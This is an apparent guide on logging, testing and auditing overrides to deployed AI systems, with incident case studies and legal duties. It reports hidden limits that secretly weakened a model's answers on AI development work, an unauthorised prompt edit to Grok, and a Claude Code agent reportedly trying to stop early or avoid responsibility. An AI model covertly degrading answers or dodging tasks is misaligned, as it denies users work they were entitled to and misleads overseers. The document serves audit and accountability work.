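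### The four verdicts

Before release, the operator decides the smallest effect that would matter and when the test will end. After the test, it calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. At the review, the operator should judge each measure in the change record separately. The examples below assume that 2.0% of the old prompt's answers are bad and that a difference of 0.4 percentage points matters.

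| Verdict | Rule | Example: change in bad answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | The whole interval is an improvement | −0.4 (−0.68 to −0.12), 17,300 conversations per group |
| Harmed | The whole interval is a decline | +0.4 (+0.09 to +0.71), 17,300 per group |
| No detectable effect | The interval includes zero and no effect large enough to matter | −0.05 (−0.34 to +0.24), 17,300 per group |
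| Not measurable | The interval includes zero and effects large enough to matter, or there is no valid comparison | −0.4 (−1.57 to +0.77), 1,000 per group |

The examples for "helped" and "not measurable" show the same improvement, but the smaller test can't rule out a substantial decline. People often report such a result as "no effect". The Copilot team instead delayed release when the data were too uncertain to rule out harm.

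Even a well-designed test can miss a decline. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) simulated tests in which some guardrail measures had worsened by exactly the largest acceptable amount. Tests designed for 80% power detected the decline about 73% of the time, and those designed for 95% power detected it about 92% of the time. An operator more worried about harm than about missing an improvement should therefore choose the size of the test to suit the guardrails.

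The interval covers only sampling error, not the chance that the grader was biased or that the comparison series would have moved differently. The record should therefore name the method next to the verdict. An entry might read: "Bad answers: helped, 0.4 points fewer (0.12 to 0.68), randomised holdout. Dangerous doses: not measurable, none seen in 17,300 conversations."

When the effect of a change is judged "not measurable", the operator still has to decide whether to keep the change. If the change added a protection against serious harm, the operator can keep it based on the original reasoning and set a new review date. If the change removed such a protection, the operator should restore it until there is better evidence.

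## Learning from many changes and from incident databases

To find out whether an operator's changes usually help, and which of last year's edits the system still needs, someone has to read the change records together, perhaps every three months, and retest the whole sequence of changes. Judging a single override doesn't show either.

### Scoring each step on the same questions

Forecasters already have a method for this, which Michael Gilliland made popular in a 2010 book. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) describes how it works. A company starts with a naive forecast, usually a copy of the last sales figure, which serves as a baseline, like the placebo in a drug trial. It also stores the software's forecast and the version each department then produces in turn. Once the sales figures arrive, the company compares each version's error with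 the previous version's. The difference is the forecast value added at that step. The company keeps the steps that help and improves or drops the rest.

An operator can do much the same with its stored configuration versions by running each one on the same questions, with the current model and a single grader, and counting the bad answers. A nearly empty prompt can stand in for the naive forecast. The table gives invented results for four edits to the fictional health assistant's prompt.

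| Version | What changed | Bad answers in 10,000 | Effect of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nearly empty prompt | 840 | |
| HI-220 | Original prompt | 620 | 220 fewer |
| HI-221 | Added "Answer in under 100 words" | 710 | 90 more |
| HI-222 | Added "Always state the maximum daily dose" | 520 | 190 fewer |
| HI-223 | Added "Suggest a pharmacist if unsure" | 500 | 20 fewer |
| HI-224 | Added "Do not repeat the question" | 505 | 5 more |

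The four edits together cut bad answers by nearly a fifth, from 620 to 505, but the length limit did harm and the last two edits had effects too small to tell from chance. For example, if the pharmacist line improved 110 answers and made 90 worse, McNemar's test gives 20² / 200 = 2, well below the 3.84 needed for significance. An operator that compared only the first and last prompts would miss these differences and be satisfied with all four edits.

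The credit each edit gets depends on the order in which the edits were made. Perhaps the length limit made the model leave out maximum doses, and the next line put them back. Part of that line's gain of 190 would then come from undoing the harm done by the length limit, and deleting the limit now might gain much less than 90. To learn what a line contributes today, staff have to remove it from the current prompt.

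The questions used to score a change also have to suit it. A warning about a recalled medicine will score zero on this month's questions if the recall ended in spring, even if the warning protected people at the time. The operator needs a separate table for each important measure.

### Counting successes by type of change

The operator can also count the verdicts in its log. Suppose 22 of its last 40 changes helped, a success rate of 55%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 70%, so the operator can't tell whether its changes usually help. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would require about 380 changes, which would take nearly 13 years at 30 changes a year.

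Splitting the log into groups leaves even fewer changes to compare. Suppose 3 of the 10 emergency changes helped (30%), compared with 19 of the other 30 (63%). If urgency made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about 14% of the time. Splitting the 40 changes by the seven reason codes would leave fewer than six per group on average. The operator should choose one or two comparisons before looking at the results, and treat the rest as ideas to check next year.

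A simple count of successful changes by direction will also be biased towards loosening filters over tightening them. The benefit of loosening a filter appears within days, as harmless questions get answers, whereas the benefit of tightening one may be a rare harm that never happens, so the verdict is often "not measurable". Regression to the mean will also make emergency changes look more effective than they were if staff judged them by comparing the days before and after.

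The measured size of a change should also reflect its effect. Adding "not" to an instruction is a tiny edit with a large effect, so for a prompt, the share of test answers that change is a better measure than the number of edited words. For a threshold, the better measure is the share of requests that the filter treats differently.

The operator should count "not measurable" verdicts separately. If 8 of the 18 changes counted as not helping were not measurable, the operator succeeded in 22 of the 32 cases it could judge, or 69%.

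With so few changes, reading the failures often teaches more than counting them. If five changes did harm and four of them were never tested on the fallback model, the missing tests are a clear problem to fix, even without a confidence interval.

### The dispute over forecast value added

Doherty thinks the method is worth using once, to show overconfident planners how often they make forecasts worse, but wasteful as a routine. Doherty works for Lokad, which sells supply chain software based on a rival approach. That approach estimates the probability of many possible sales levels and looks for the decision with the best financial result.

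Doherty's main objection is that the method can only separate lucky changes from unlucky ones. If the marketing department raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, marketing gets the credit even if sales rose for another reason. This is true of a single change but much less so of a long series. In an example from Gilliland's book, a forecast that several departments had agreed on in meetings was less accurate than an alternative in 11 weeks out of 13. If the two forecasts had been equally good and each week were a coin toss, the agreed forecast would lose in 11 or more weeks only about 1% of the time. The company can therefore stop holding the meetings without first finding out why they fail.

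Luck is a bigger problem for an operator with only 30 changes a year. Replaying the same questions on both prompts removes some of it, but the score doesn't show whether the author's reason for a change was right. For example, a line meant to stop outdated advice may have helped only because it made the answers longer.

Another objection is that greater accuracy does not always add value. In a debate that Lokad hosted, its chief executive, Joannes Vermorel, argued that a 90% accurate forecast and a 60% accurate one can lead to the same order, for example when there is a minimum order quantity. Likewise, 100 fewer bad answers may be worth little if those answers were only clumsily worded. Doherty adds that departments may change forecasts just to show some "value added", which even supporters of the method acknowledge. An operator should therefore score its changes but not use the scores to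 rank employees.

Doherty also cites the M5 forecasting competition, which used sales data from Walmart. The 50 best entries all used machine learning, and a student with little forecasting knowledge built the winner. This is good evidence for better software, but the competition compared machine learning with statistical methods, so it doesn't show whether someone who knew that a shop was about to close could have improved the winning forecast.

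Jeff Baker, who teaches supply chain management at MIT, took the other side in the debate. Baker accepted that sales staff bring bias but wanted companies to correct it and keep the staff involved. Under Baker's approach, anyone who adjusts a forecast should state their assumptions, and someone should check them the following month. If salespeople always forecast too high because they don't trust the company to have enough stock, the company can then address that distrust. Vermorel answered that once a company sets up a procedure for overrides, people will use it whether or not they have anything to add. Baker partly addressed this problem with a measure used at the food company Kraft Heinz, which tracks how many forecasts people leave unchanged. An AI operator could similarly track how many complaints it investigates and closes without changing anything.

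Baker and Vermorel agreed that the knowledge behind good corrections should be built into the system so that nobody has to keep adding it by hand. Baker would automate any input that proved valuable over time, while Vermorel wants staff to give their knowledge to the specialist who writes the forecasting algorithm.

### Why overrides pile up

Doherty quotes a finding by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets that a planner's previous forecast adjustment prompted a further one, mostly in the same direction. Unlike a forecast adjustment, which stops mattering once the month is over, a line in a system prompt stays there until someone deletes it.

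Knowing that an expert has already made a correction does little to stop people from making their own. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, showed 86 business students the same forecasts of invented share prices. They told half that the forecasts came straight from software, and the other half that an expert had already adjusted them. The first group changed 73% of the forecasts and the second 72%.

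Explanations made a much bigger difference. In a second experiment with 128 students, an expert had actually adjusted the forecasts, and some students saw the expert's reasons. Students who saw no reasons changed 77% of the forecasts, while those who saw reasons changed 52%, or 57% if they also saw the software's original number. Students who saw reasons but no original numbers changed 40% of the forecasts when they found the reason helpful and about 70% when they found it useless or misleading.

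The participants were students with no background information, so the percentages won't apply to people who edit prompts. But the results support keeping the reason for each line where the next editor will see it. The explanations also led students to leave more of the expert's adjusted forecasts unchanged, even though those forecasts were no more accurate than the software's. This suggests that a well-written reason can keep a useless override in place, so the next editor should see the measured outcome beside the reason.

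People also interfere less with something they helped to make. Önkal and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which people who had helped choose the forecasting method changed 16% of its forecasts, while people with little involvement changed 37%. A new team that inherits a prompt may therefore be quick to add its own lines. The old team may be slow to delete the lines it wrote, which is a good reason for someone else to decide when to retire them.

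Ten lines added to a prompt make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 40 lines make 780. An editor who can't tell what an old line does will usually find it safer to add another than to remove it, because people will blame the editor if a deletion causes harm but are unlikely to notice that the prompt is too long.

### Keeping, removing or replacing an old override

The operator should review each override when it expires, and review all of them when the main model changes, because a new model may not have the faults that the overrides corrected. If an override has no change record, staff can look for its date and author in the prompt's history and write a record, marking the reason as a guess.

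1. Check whether the original reason still applies.

2. Run the cases that prompted the override again, without it, on every model that receives the prompt. Suppose a wrong dose used to appear in 3 runs out of 10. If the fault were still as common, ten correct answers in a row would occur about 3% of the time, and 20 in a row less than 0.1% of the time.

3. Remove the override from the complete current configuration and run the full test set. Then remove it together with any related lines, in case another line has been hiding its effect.

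The override should stay if the fault comes back without it. It should also stay if it guards against a serious harm too rare for the tests to detect, unless the reason for it has clearly gone. An override that stays needs a new review date so that it isn't forgotten.

The operator should remove a line if the fault doesn't return without it and nothing else gets worse by more than the operator decided beforehand to accept. A line about style or format should also go if it shows no benefit, since every extra line can interact with the others. The removal is itself an override, so it needs its own change record, gradual release and rollback trigger.

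*Replacing* the override by retraining makes sense if the system still needs the behaviour, staff understand the cause, and the override handles it awkwardly. A long list of exceptions for harmless medical questions, for example, belongs in a filter's training data. The old override stays until the retrained model or filter passes the same tests without it. OpenAI's goblin instruction is a good candidate for this test once a model trained without the faulty reward is available. An operator that uses another company's model can't retrain it, but can send the supplier the failing cases and test each new version without the workaround.

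### What public incident databases record

An operator's own log is short and doesn't include the mistakes other companies have made. Public databases of AI incidents might fill that gap, but they were designed to record harm rather than repairs.

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modelling it on accident records in aviation and nuclear power. Anyone can submit a report, and people review it before publication. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Most are news articles, and several may describe the same incident. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, after editors added 148 incidents in three months.

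Those additions can't be used to measure how often AI causes harm. They include a cluster from Kosovo because the database's editor, Atherton, searched for older incidents there that the international press had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger collection, *AIM*, which listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software gathers news events and language models sort them. The total is not comparable with the AI Incident Database's because it includes hazards, which are things that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry from December records Elon Musk's warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

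The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) also proposes a shared format. McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) credits this framework with starting work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO.

MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test of how reliable this classification is. Two experts rated ten incidents, and their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, four of eight models agreed with the experts' final ratings less than chance would predict. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other on all five scales. MIT had used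 the same ten incidents to improve the instructions, so the model may do worse on others.

MIT plans to reclassify the whole collection with the new model and prompt. Anyone who compares counts of severe incidents from before and after will need to know which version produced each count. Operators likewise need to know which version of their own AI graders produced each result.

| Collection | What an entry records | Where an operator's fix may appear |
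|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Number, date, description, alleged developer, deployer and victims, news reports, any official response | In the description, a news report or a response |
| OECD monitor | Date, country, summary, industry, people affected, type of harm, the AI system's task | In the AI-written summary |
| MIT tracker | Severity, EU risk level, cause, and broad and detailed types of risk | Not among its five classifications |

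None of the three has a separate field for the fix, its date or its result. The AI Incident Database comes closest with its official responses. Its *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* calls for a company to explain what happened, why, how it is repairing the damage and how it will prevent a repeat. The company answers in free text and isn't asked to report later whether the fix worked. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that companies had submitted very few responses.

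### Two incidents and what their entries preserve

The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 is a useful test of incident databases, because one override caused the harm and another ended it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* records the date, the companies involved, the people harmed and 22 news reports. Its description covers Grok's remarks about "white genocide" but not the prompt edit that caused them. An automatic classification labels the incident as caused by a human, intentional and after deployment, but those labels would also fit someone who used a chatbot to spread lies. A researcher therefore can't use these labels to list every incident that began with a prompt edit.

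The attached articles include details that are missing from the entry's own fields. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes xAI's statement, which gives the time of the edit. Another article in the AI Incident Database reports xAI's assurance that it had reversed the change, and adds that some users could apparently still trigger the behavior by asking Grok to "jork it". That report is the closest thing to a test of the fix, and it suggests the fix was incomplete. To reconstruct the change, an investigator would also need the exact words of the edit, the time xAI reversed it, and the configuration versions before and after.

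A response from the operator can improve an entry considerably. In July 2026, the chat service Discord admitted that it had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts for posting harmless images such as spreadsheets and chessboards. A bug was responsible, so this was not an override. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) links to and summarises Discord's explanation. The image filter was supposed to pause a user's uploads while staff checked a flagged picture, but the bug banned the account instead and stopped the system from lifting the ban once staff had cleared the picture.

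The serious fault behind Discord's wrongful bans was in what the software did after its image filter made a false match. Discord expected some false matches. The OECD monitor's entry, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), blames the AI for confusing grids with illegal content, and someone who relied on it might spend months improving the filter.

Both entries mention the repair, but neither gives a date for it or confirms that it worked. The AI Incident Database states that Discord reinstated the affected accounts. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that a note by users on Discord's post disputed this. A field for the result should therefore also record who checked that result.

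### What aviation does differently

McGregor thinks companies stay silent mainly because they fear lawsuits. An honest account of what went wrong helps engineers, but it also helps someone suing the company. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements.

Aviation has reduced a similar fear. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details before publishing a report. Under certain conditions, the regulator waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. McGregor credits this blameless approach with making people willing to report.

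A similar system for AI could collect the near misses that public databases lack. If an operator releases a bad prompt and restores the old one ten minutes later, no journalist will write about it, but other operators could learn from the mistake. These reports wouldn't measure how common such mistakes are, because people would choose which ones to send.

Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, while a report about a chatbot that kept mentioning goblins would immediately identify its maker. The promise made to people who file aviation reports also protects them from a regulator's penalties, whereas an AI company worries about having to pay damages in court. A confidential system would probably work best for employees' reports of ordinary mistakes, such as a skipped test or a rollback that missed one server.

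### Linking incidents and changes

A company should give each incident and each change a permanent number, and incident and change records should cite each other by number. One incident may need several fixes, and one change may contribute to several incidents, so each record needs room for several numbers. The links should also distinguish changes that preceded an incident from changes that staff have shown caused it.

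Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Plan Form* is a useful starting point. It has separate fields for when an incident occurred and when someone discovered it, and asks for the AI system's name, vendor and version. The configuration version belongs in the version field. The following record is for the health assistant's wrong dose for a two-year-old.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident number | INC-31 |
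| Occurred and discovered | Saturday 6 June 2026, 21:55 and 22:40 |
| Configuration version | HI-231 |
| Changes that preceded it | CR-117, the latest prompt edit. Ruled out, because the previous version had the same fault. |
| Confirmed cause | CR-87, a table of adult doses added to the prompt in April. Staff confirmed this by ablation on 8 June. |
| Fixes | CR-118, emergency block on questions about children's doses, 6 June, 22:50. CR-119, table removed and block lifted, 9 June. |
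| Result | No wrong doses in 3,000 test runs without the table. Checked by the clinical safety lead. |
| Public database number | None yet |

The record for CR-87 should get a new entry that refers to INC-31. CR-87 may have received the verdict "helped" at its May review, perhaps because answers about adult doses improved. Without the new entry, whoever next reviews the log would still count CR-87 as a success.

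If the incident later appears in a public database, the operator adds the database's incident number to its own record. Its official response can give the number and date of each fix, a plain description of it and the result of the check, while keeping the full prompt and the users' conversations private. Outside researchers who want to know more can ask about a specific change, such as CR-87, by number.

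Linked records also show how many changes caused no incident, which an incident database can't show. Four incidents after prompt edits is a much higher rate if the operator made five edits than if it made 200.

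## Disclosure, legal duties and outside audit

Even if an operator carefully links its incidents and changes, outsiders have to trust its log unless they can test it. An auditor with access to the live system can do so, but users see only what the company publishes and have to infer the rest from how the product behaves. Few laws yet require a record of each override, though several will apply to overrides that have serious effects.

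### How an auditor checks a log

Financial auditors check a company's books in both directions. They trace ledger entries back to invoices to find entries that someone made up, and they trace invoices to the ledger to find transactions that someone left out. A change log needs both checks, because even if every recorded change is well documented, others may be missing.

To find omissions, the auditor checks the live system against the log. A program picks random times and, for each one, a random server and group of users. It copies the configuration from that server, including the full text that reaches the model, and compares its hash with that of the version logged for that time and group. Checking only the stored prompt file would not be enough, because a code update can bring back old instructions, as xAI reported of Grok in July 2025.

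If the live system and the log disagree for a share *q* of the time, the chance that *n* independent checks find at least one mismatch is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the log were wrong 5% of the time, an auditor making 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one error. Sixty clean checks are therefore good evidence that the log is wrong less than about 5% of the time.

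That still leaves room for serious faults, since 5% of a three-month period is four and a half days. Grok's old instructions ran for 16 hours, or 0.7% of such a period, and 60 checks would have had only a 36% chance of catching them. An auditor needs 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch that exists 1% of the time. A program can do that many, so the auditor should automate the comparison and spend time making sure that it works. One way is to make a harmless, unrecorded change on a test system and see whether the program reports it.

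The formula also assumes that staff can't predict the checks. If they know that the auditor checks every Monday at nine, they can restore the approved prompt by then. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as a new prompt taking ten minutes to reach every server. The auditor and operator should agree beforehand how long a delay is normal, and the auditor should investigate any mismatch that lasts longer.

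In the other direction, the auditor starts from the change records and looks for the evidence behind them. If an operator makes 30 changes a year, the auditor can read all the records. Sampling them would be risky. If three of the 30 had no evidence behind them, a random sample of ten would miss all three 28% of the time. At an operator with thousands of changes, the auditor can read every emergency change and every change that could seriously hurt someone, plus a random sample of the rest.

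For each change, the auditor finds the original complaints, test results and approval, and checks when each was recorded. The prediction should come before the release, and so should the approval, unless the change was an emergency. For the fictional health assistant's threshold change, the auditor would open the 300 blocked questions that the pharmacists reviewed and count how many they had marked harmless. If the operator has deleted the questions for privacy, the auditor can check only the totals, so the audit should happen before the deletion date.

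The auditor then reruns some of the tests on the stored configuration versions. A filter should give the same question nearly the same score each time, so a different score needs an explanation. Results for the main model vary more. Suppose the logged result is 0.4 percentage points fewer bad answers, give or take 0.28, and a rerun of the same size shows only 0.1 points fewer. The margin on the difference is 0.28 × √2, or about 0.4 points, so the gap of 0.3 could be chance.

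A pattern across many reruns is more informative than a single one. If the log was accurate and each rerun was equally likely to come out above or below the recorded figure, nine or more out of ten would come out worse only about 1% of the time. But even with an accurate log, results are normally somewhat worse on rerun, because operators tend to keep the changes whose tests happened to go well.

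Finally, the auditor looks for changes that nobody recorded, which a hash chain can't reveal. The auditor can search the answer log for versions without a change record and compare the login records of administrators' consoles with the approved releases. A sudden rise in complaints that matches no recorded change is also worth investigating, because it may come from a supplier's update.

### What companies publish

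xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in a public repository after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. Willison, who found in July that its history lacked one of the lines xAI had blamed, noted that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. That would help to keep the files current, but it wouldn't capture text that other code adds to the prompt later. The repository is good evidence of the instructions xAI chose to publish, but an outsider can't use it to establish what Grok was reading on a particular day.

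Anthropic publishes the system prompts of Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists new features, improvements and bug fixes by version. Some entries cover small details, such as one from late 2026 recording that the tool's design guidance now treats two particular typefaces as good defaults. But users may still miss the changes that matter to them in a long changelog. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who felt it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one, and who asked Anthropic at least to announce such changes. The request is reasonable, because a benchmark score depends on the whole configuration tested, including the system prompt.

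OpenAI's release notes give the date and purpose of an edit, such as making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users then know what to expect, but they would need the old and new wording to test what else the edit did. xAI's repository includes the wording, but not necessarily the reason for a change.

Operators have reason to keep filter thresholds private, since attackers could use them. They could instead publish the time of every release and a hash of the new configuration, with a random string added before hashing to make the settings hard to guess. Users would then know when something had changed, and researchers could state which version they had tested. An auditor could later check the public list against the private log.

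### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic disclosed its covert limits on AI development work in one paragraph of a 319-page system card when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Users saw a notice when the cybersecurity or biology filter acted, but not when these limits weakened an answer, such as one about the infrastructure for training large models. A user who read the system card would have known the limits existed, but not whether they had affected a particular answer.

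Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that this strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the day after launch. Flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

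Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reasons for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it no longer triggers a notice, which shows them where the boundary is. To withstand this, the filter needs a wider safety margin, so it blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic thought it could make a hidden safeguard narrower and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

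The argument is sound, but hiding a limit makes probing harder without preventing it. A determined user can still notice suspiciously poor answers by running the code Fable 5 wrote or by comparing its answers with another model's.

Hidden false positives may also harm each affected user far more than visible ones. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic means 300 requests in every million. Suppose 100 of those 300 were harmless, and that a visible filter with a wider margin would flag 700 harmless requests. The hidden filter would then wrongly affect a seventh as many people. But if a visible switch wastes five minutes of someone's time, the hidden filter does more harm overall once a weakened answer wastes more than 35 minutes. A programmer who trusts the answer and builds on it could easily lose a day.

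The 0.03% also leaves out people whose requests were never flagged. Once they know the model may secretly hold back, they have reason to suspect any poor answer. People whose requests were wrongly flagged can't report the mistake if they don't know a filter affected them, so the operator loses its easiest source of evidence about false positives.

Operators can avoid most of these problems by keeping the filter's rules and threshold secret while telling users when it has acted. This makes the filter somewhat less precise, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. Disclosure also doesn't satisfy critics who objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while hindering others, and Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusal.

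### What outsiders can infer without the log

The best-known outside attempt to reconstruct an operator's changes came from users of Claude Code in April 2026. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, with filing the complaint on GitHub, and Ben Vanik with the data analysis. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports the figures, which cover 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. The files contain 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions by which Claude reads a file, edits one or runs a command.

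The analysis found that Claude read 6.6 files for each edit from 30 January to 12 February, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. These measures are useful because programmers can count them without judging the quality of the code, though the measures don't directly show whether the code got worse.

The report attributed the decline that users noticed on 8 March to reduced thinking. A change that hid Claude's reasoning from users had spread during early March, and it affected over half of the reasoning recorded that day. The report estimated the amount of hidden reasoning from the length of a signature that the software attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks with visible reasoning, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical amount of reasoning had fallen by about two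 thirds in late February, before the hiding began.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only what users saw and did not reduce the model's thinking. He named two other changes: the model began setting the length of its own thinking when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, and the default effort fell to medium on 3 March (4 March in Anthropic's later account). The outsiders had found a real change in the logs but had probably overestimated the importance of the hidden text.

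Their data also raise a question about Anthropic's explanation, which traced the complaints to three changes, the earliest on 4 March. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, so the three changes can't account for most of that fall. The new model and its way of choosing how long to think fit the timing better, but so might a change in the work Laurenzo's team was doing.

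The analysis has other limits. It covers only four projects from one group of users, and Claude itself wrote the report. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, which left only two weeks of normal activity for comparison. In early March the team also went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more. The number of times a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility rose from zero to 173, but this result is weaker than it looks. The team built the script in response to the bad sessions and added phrases from them, so it was bound to find more cases there.

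A stronger outside test would ask the product the same questions every day and compare the answers. That would rule out changes in users' own work as the cause, but it would show only that something had changed and roughly when. Finding the cause requires the operator's log. Without that log, the argument dragged on. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response, and LeadDev quoted a software executive saying that the company's full account came about seven weeks after the first change.

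### Legal duties in December 2026

Whether a law covers an override usually depends on what the system is for and what the edit does to it.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Do they cover a prompt or threshold edit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Yes, if it weakens the safeguards |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Yes, with duties that depend on its effect |
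| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Apply since 2 August 2025 | Only if it affects a serious risk or responds to a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Applies since 1 January 2026 | Usually not, unless the developer's published safety framework relies on what changed |
| US change-control plans for AI medical devices | Available now | Yes, if the plan describes it |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Not settled |

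#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties and added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not intended for this purpose if they can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The regulation gives "safe prompt design" and content filters as examples of safeguards, so an operator that loosens an image filter could break the law without changing the model's weights. The ban doesn't require a change log, but without one an operator will struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate on a given day.

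The legal duties most like keeping a change log apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. These systems must automatically record events while they run, and companies generally have to keep the records for at least six months. The records may show what the system did but not why someone changed its threshold. It helps that the technical documentation must also describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and that the company supplying the system must have procedures for managing modifications. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a standard on quality management, which covers such procedures, came out in October 2026, while the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development.

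A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider then has to assess the system again, whether or not anyone retrained the model. Correcting a typo in a CV-screening tool's prompt would not qualify. Changing the score at which the tool rejects applicants might qualify if it made the tool less accurate for some groups and the provider had not already assessed that range of scores.

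Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply stay exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the law firm Cooley, such a change brings in the full set of duties. A single prompt edit will rarely be enough, but a long series of edits might be, and the Act sets no threshold. An operator relying on the exemption should record every edit after the start date to show how little the design has changed. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

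Providers of high-risk systems also need a plan for monitoring them after release. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that the European Commission no longer has to set a binding template for this plan and will instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027. An operator could sensibly use the plan to measure the effects of overrides, though it doesn't have to list every one.

If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, the provider must report it, usually within 15 days and sooner in the worst cases. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then. A prompt edit is not reportable in itself, though the harm it causes may be. Until providers have told the authorities, they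 must not investigate in ways that alter the system and could obscure the cause. An operator that makes an emergency change after an accident should therefore preserve the old configuration.

Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems, but providers of the models behind the leading ones have separate duties. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures to address them". If a company tightens a filter after such an incident, the change may belong in the report.

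Under the amendments in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office has further powers to investigate a company that makes both the model and the product. It may inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, demand access to the system and order the company to keep documents. However, keeping documents won't show why someone overrode the system if nobody recorded the reason.

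#### The United States

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law leaves large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and few would count a prompt edit.

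SB 53 can still cover a filter override. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. If the framework promises a biology filter and staff switch that filter off, the company is no longer following it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

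The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles planned changes more practically by letting a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, a plan might let the manufacturer move the alarm threshold within a fixed range as long as the software still catches 95% of strokes in a set test. The plan is much like an IT department's template for standard changes, except that the regulator approves it.

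If a change falls outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally needs new permission. It documents smaller changes in its own files. An assistant that only gives general health information may not be a medical device. If it isn't, these requirements don't apply, but a careless threshold edit could still lead to a dangerous dose.

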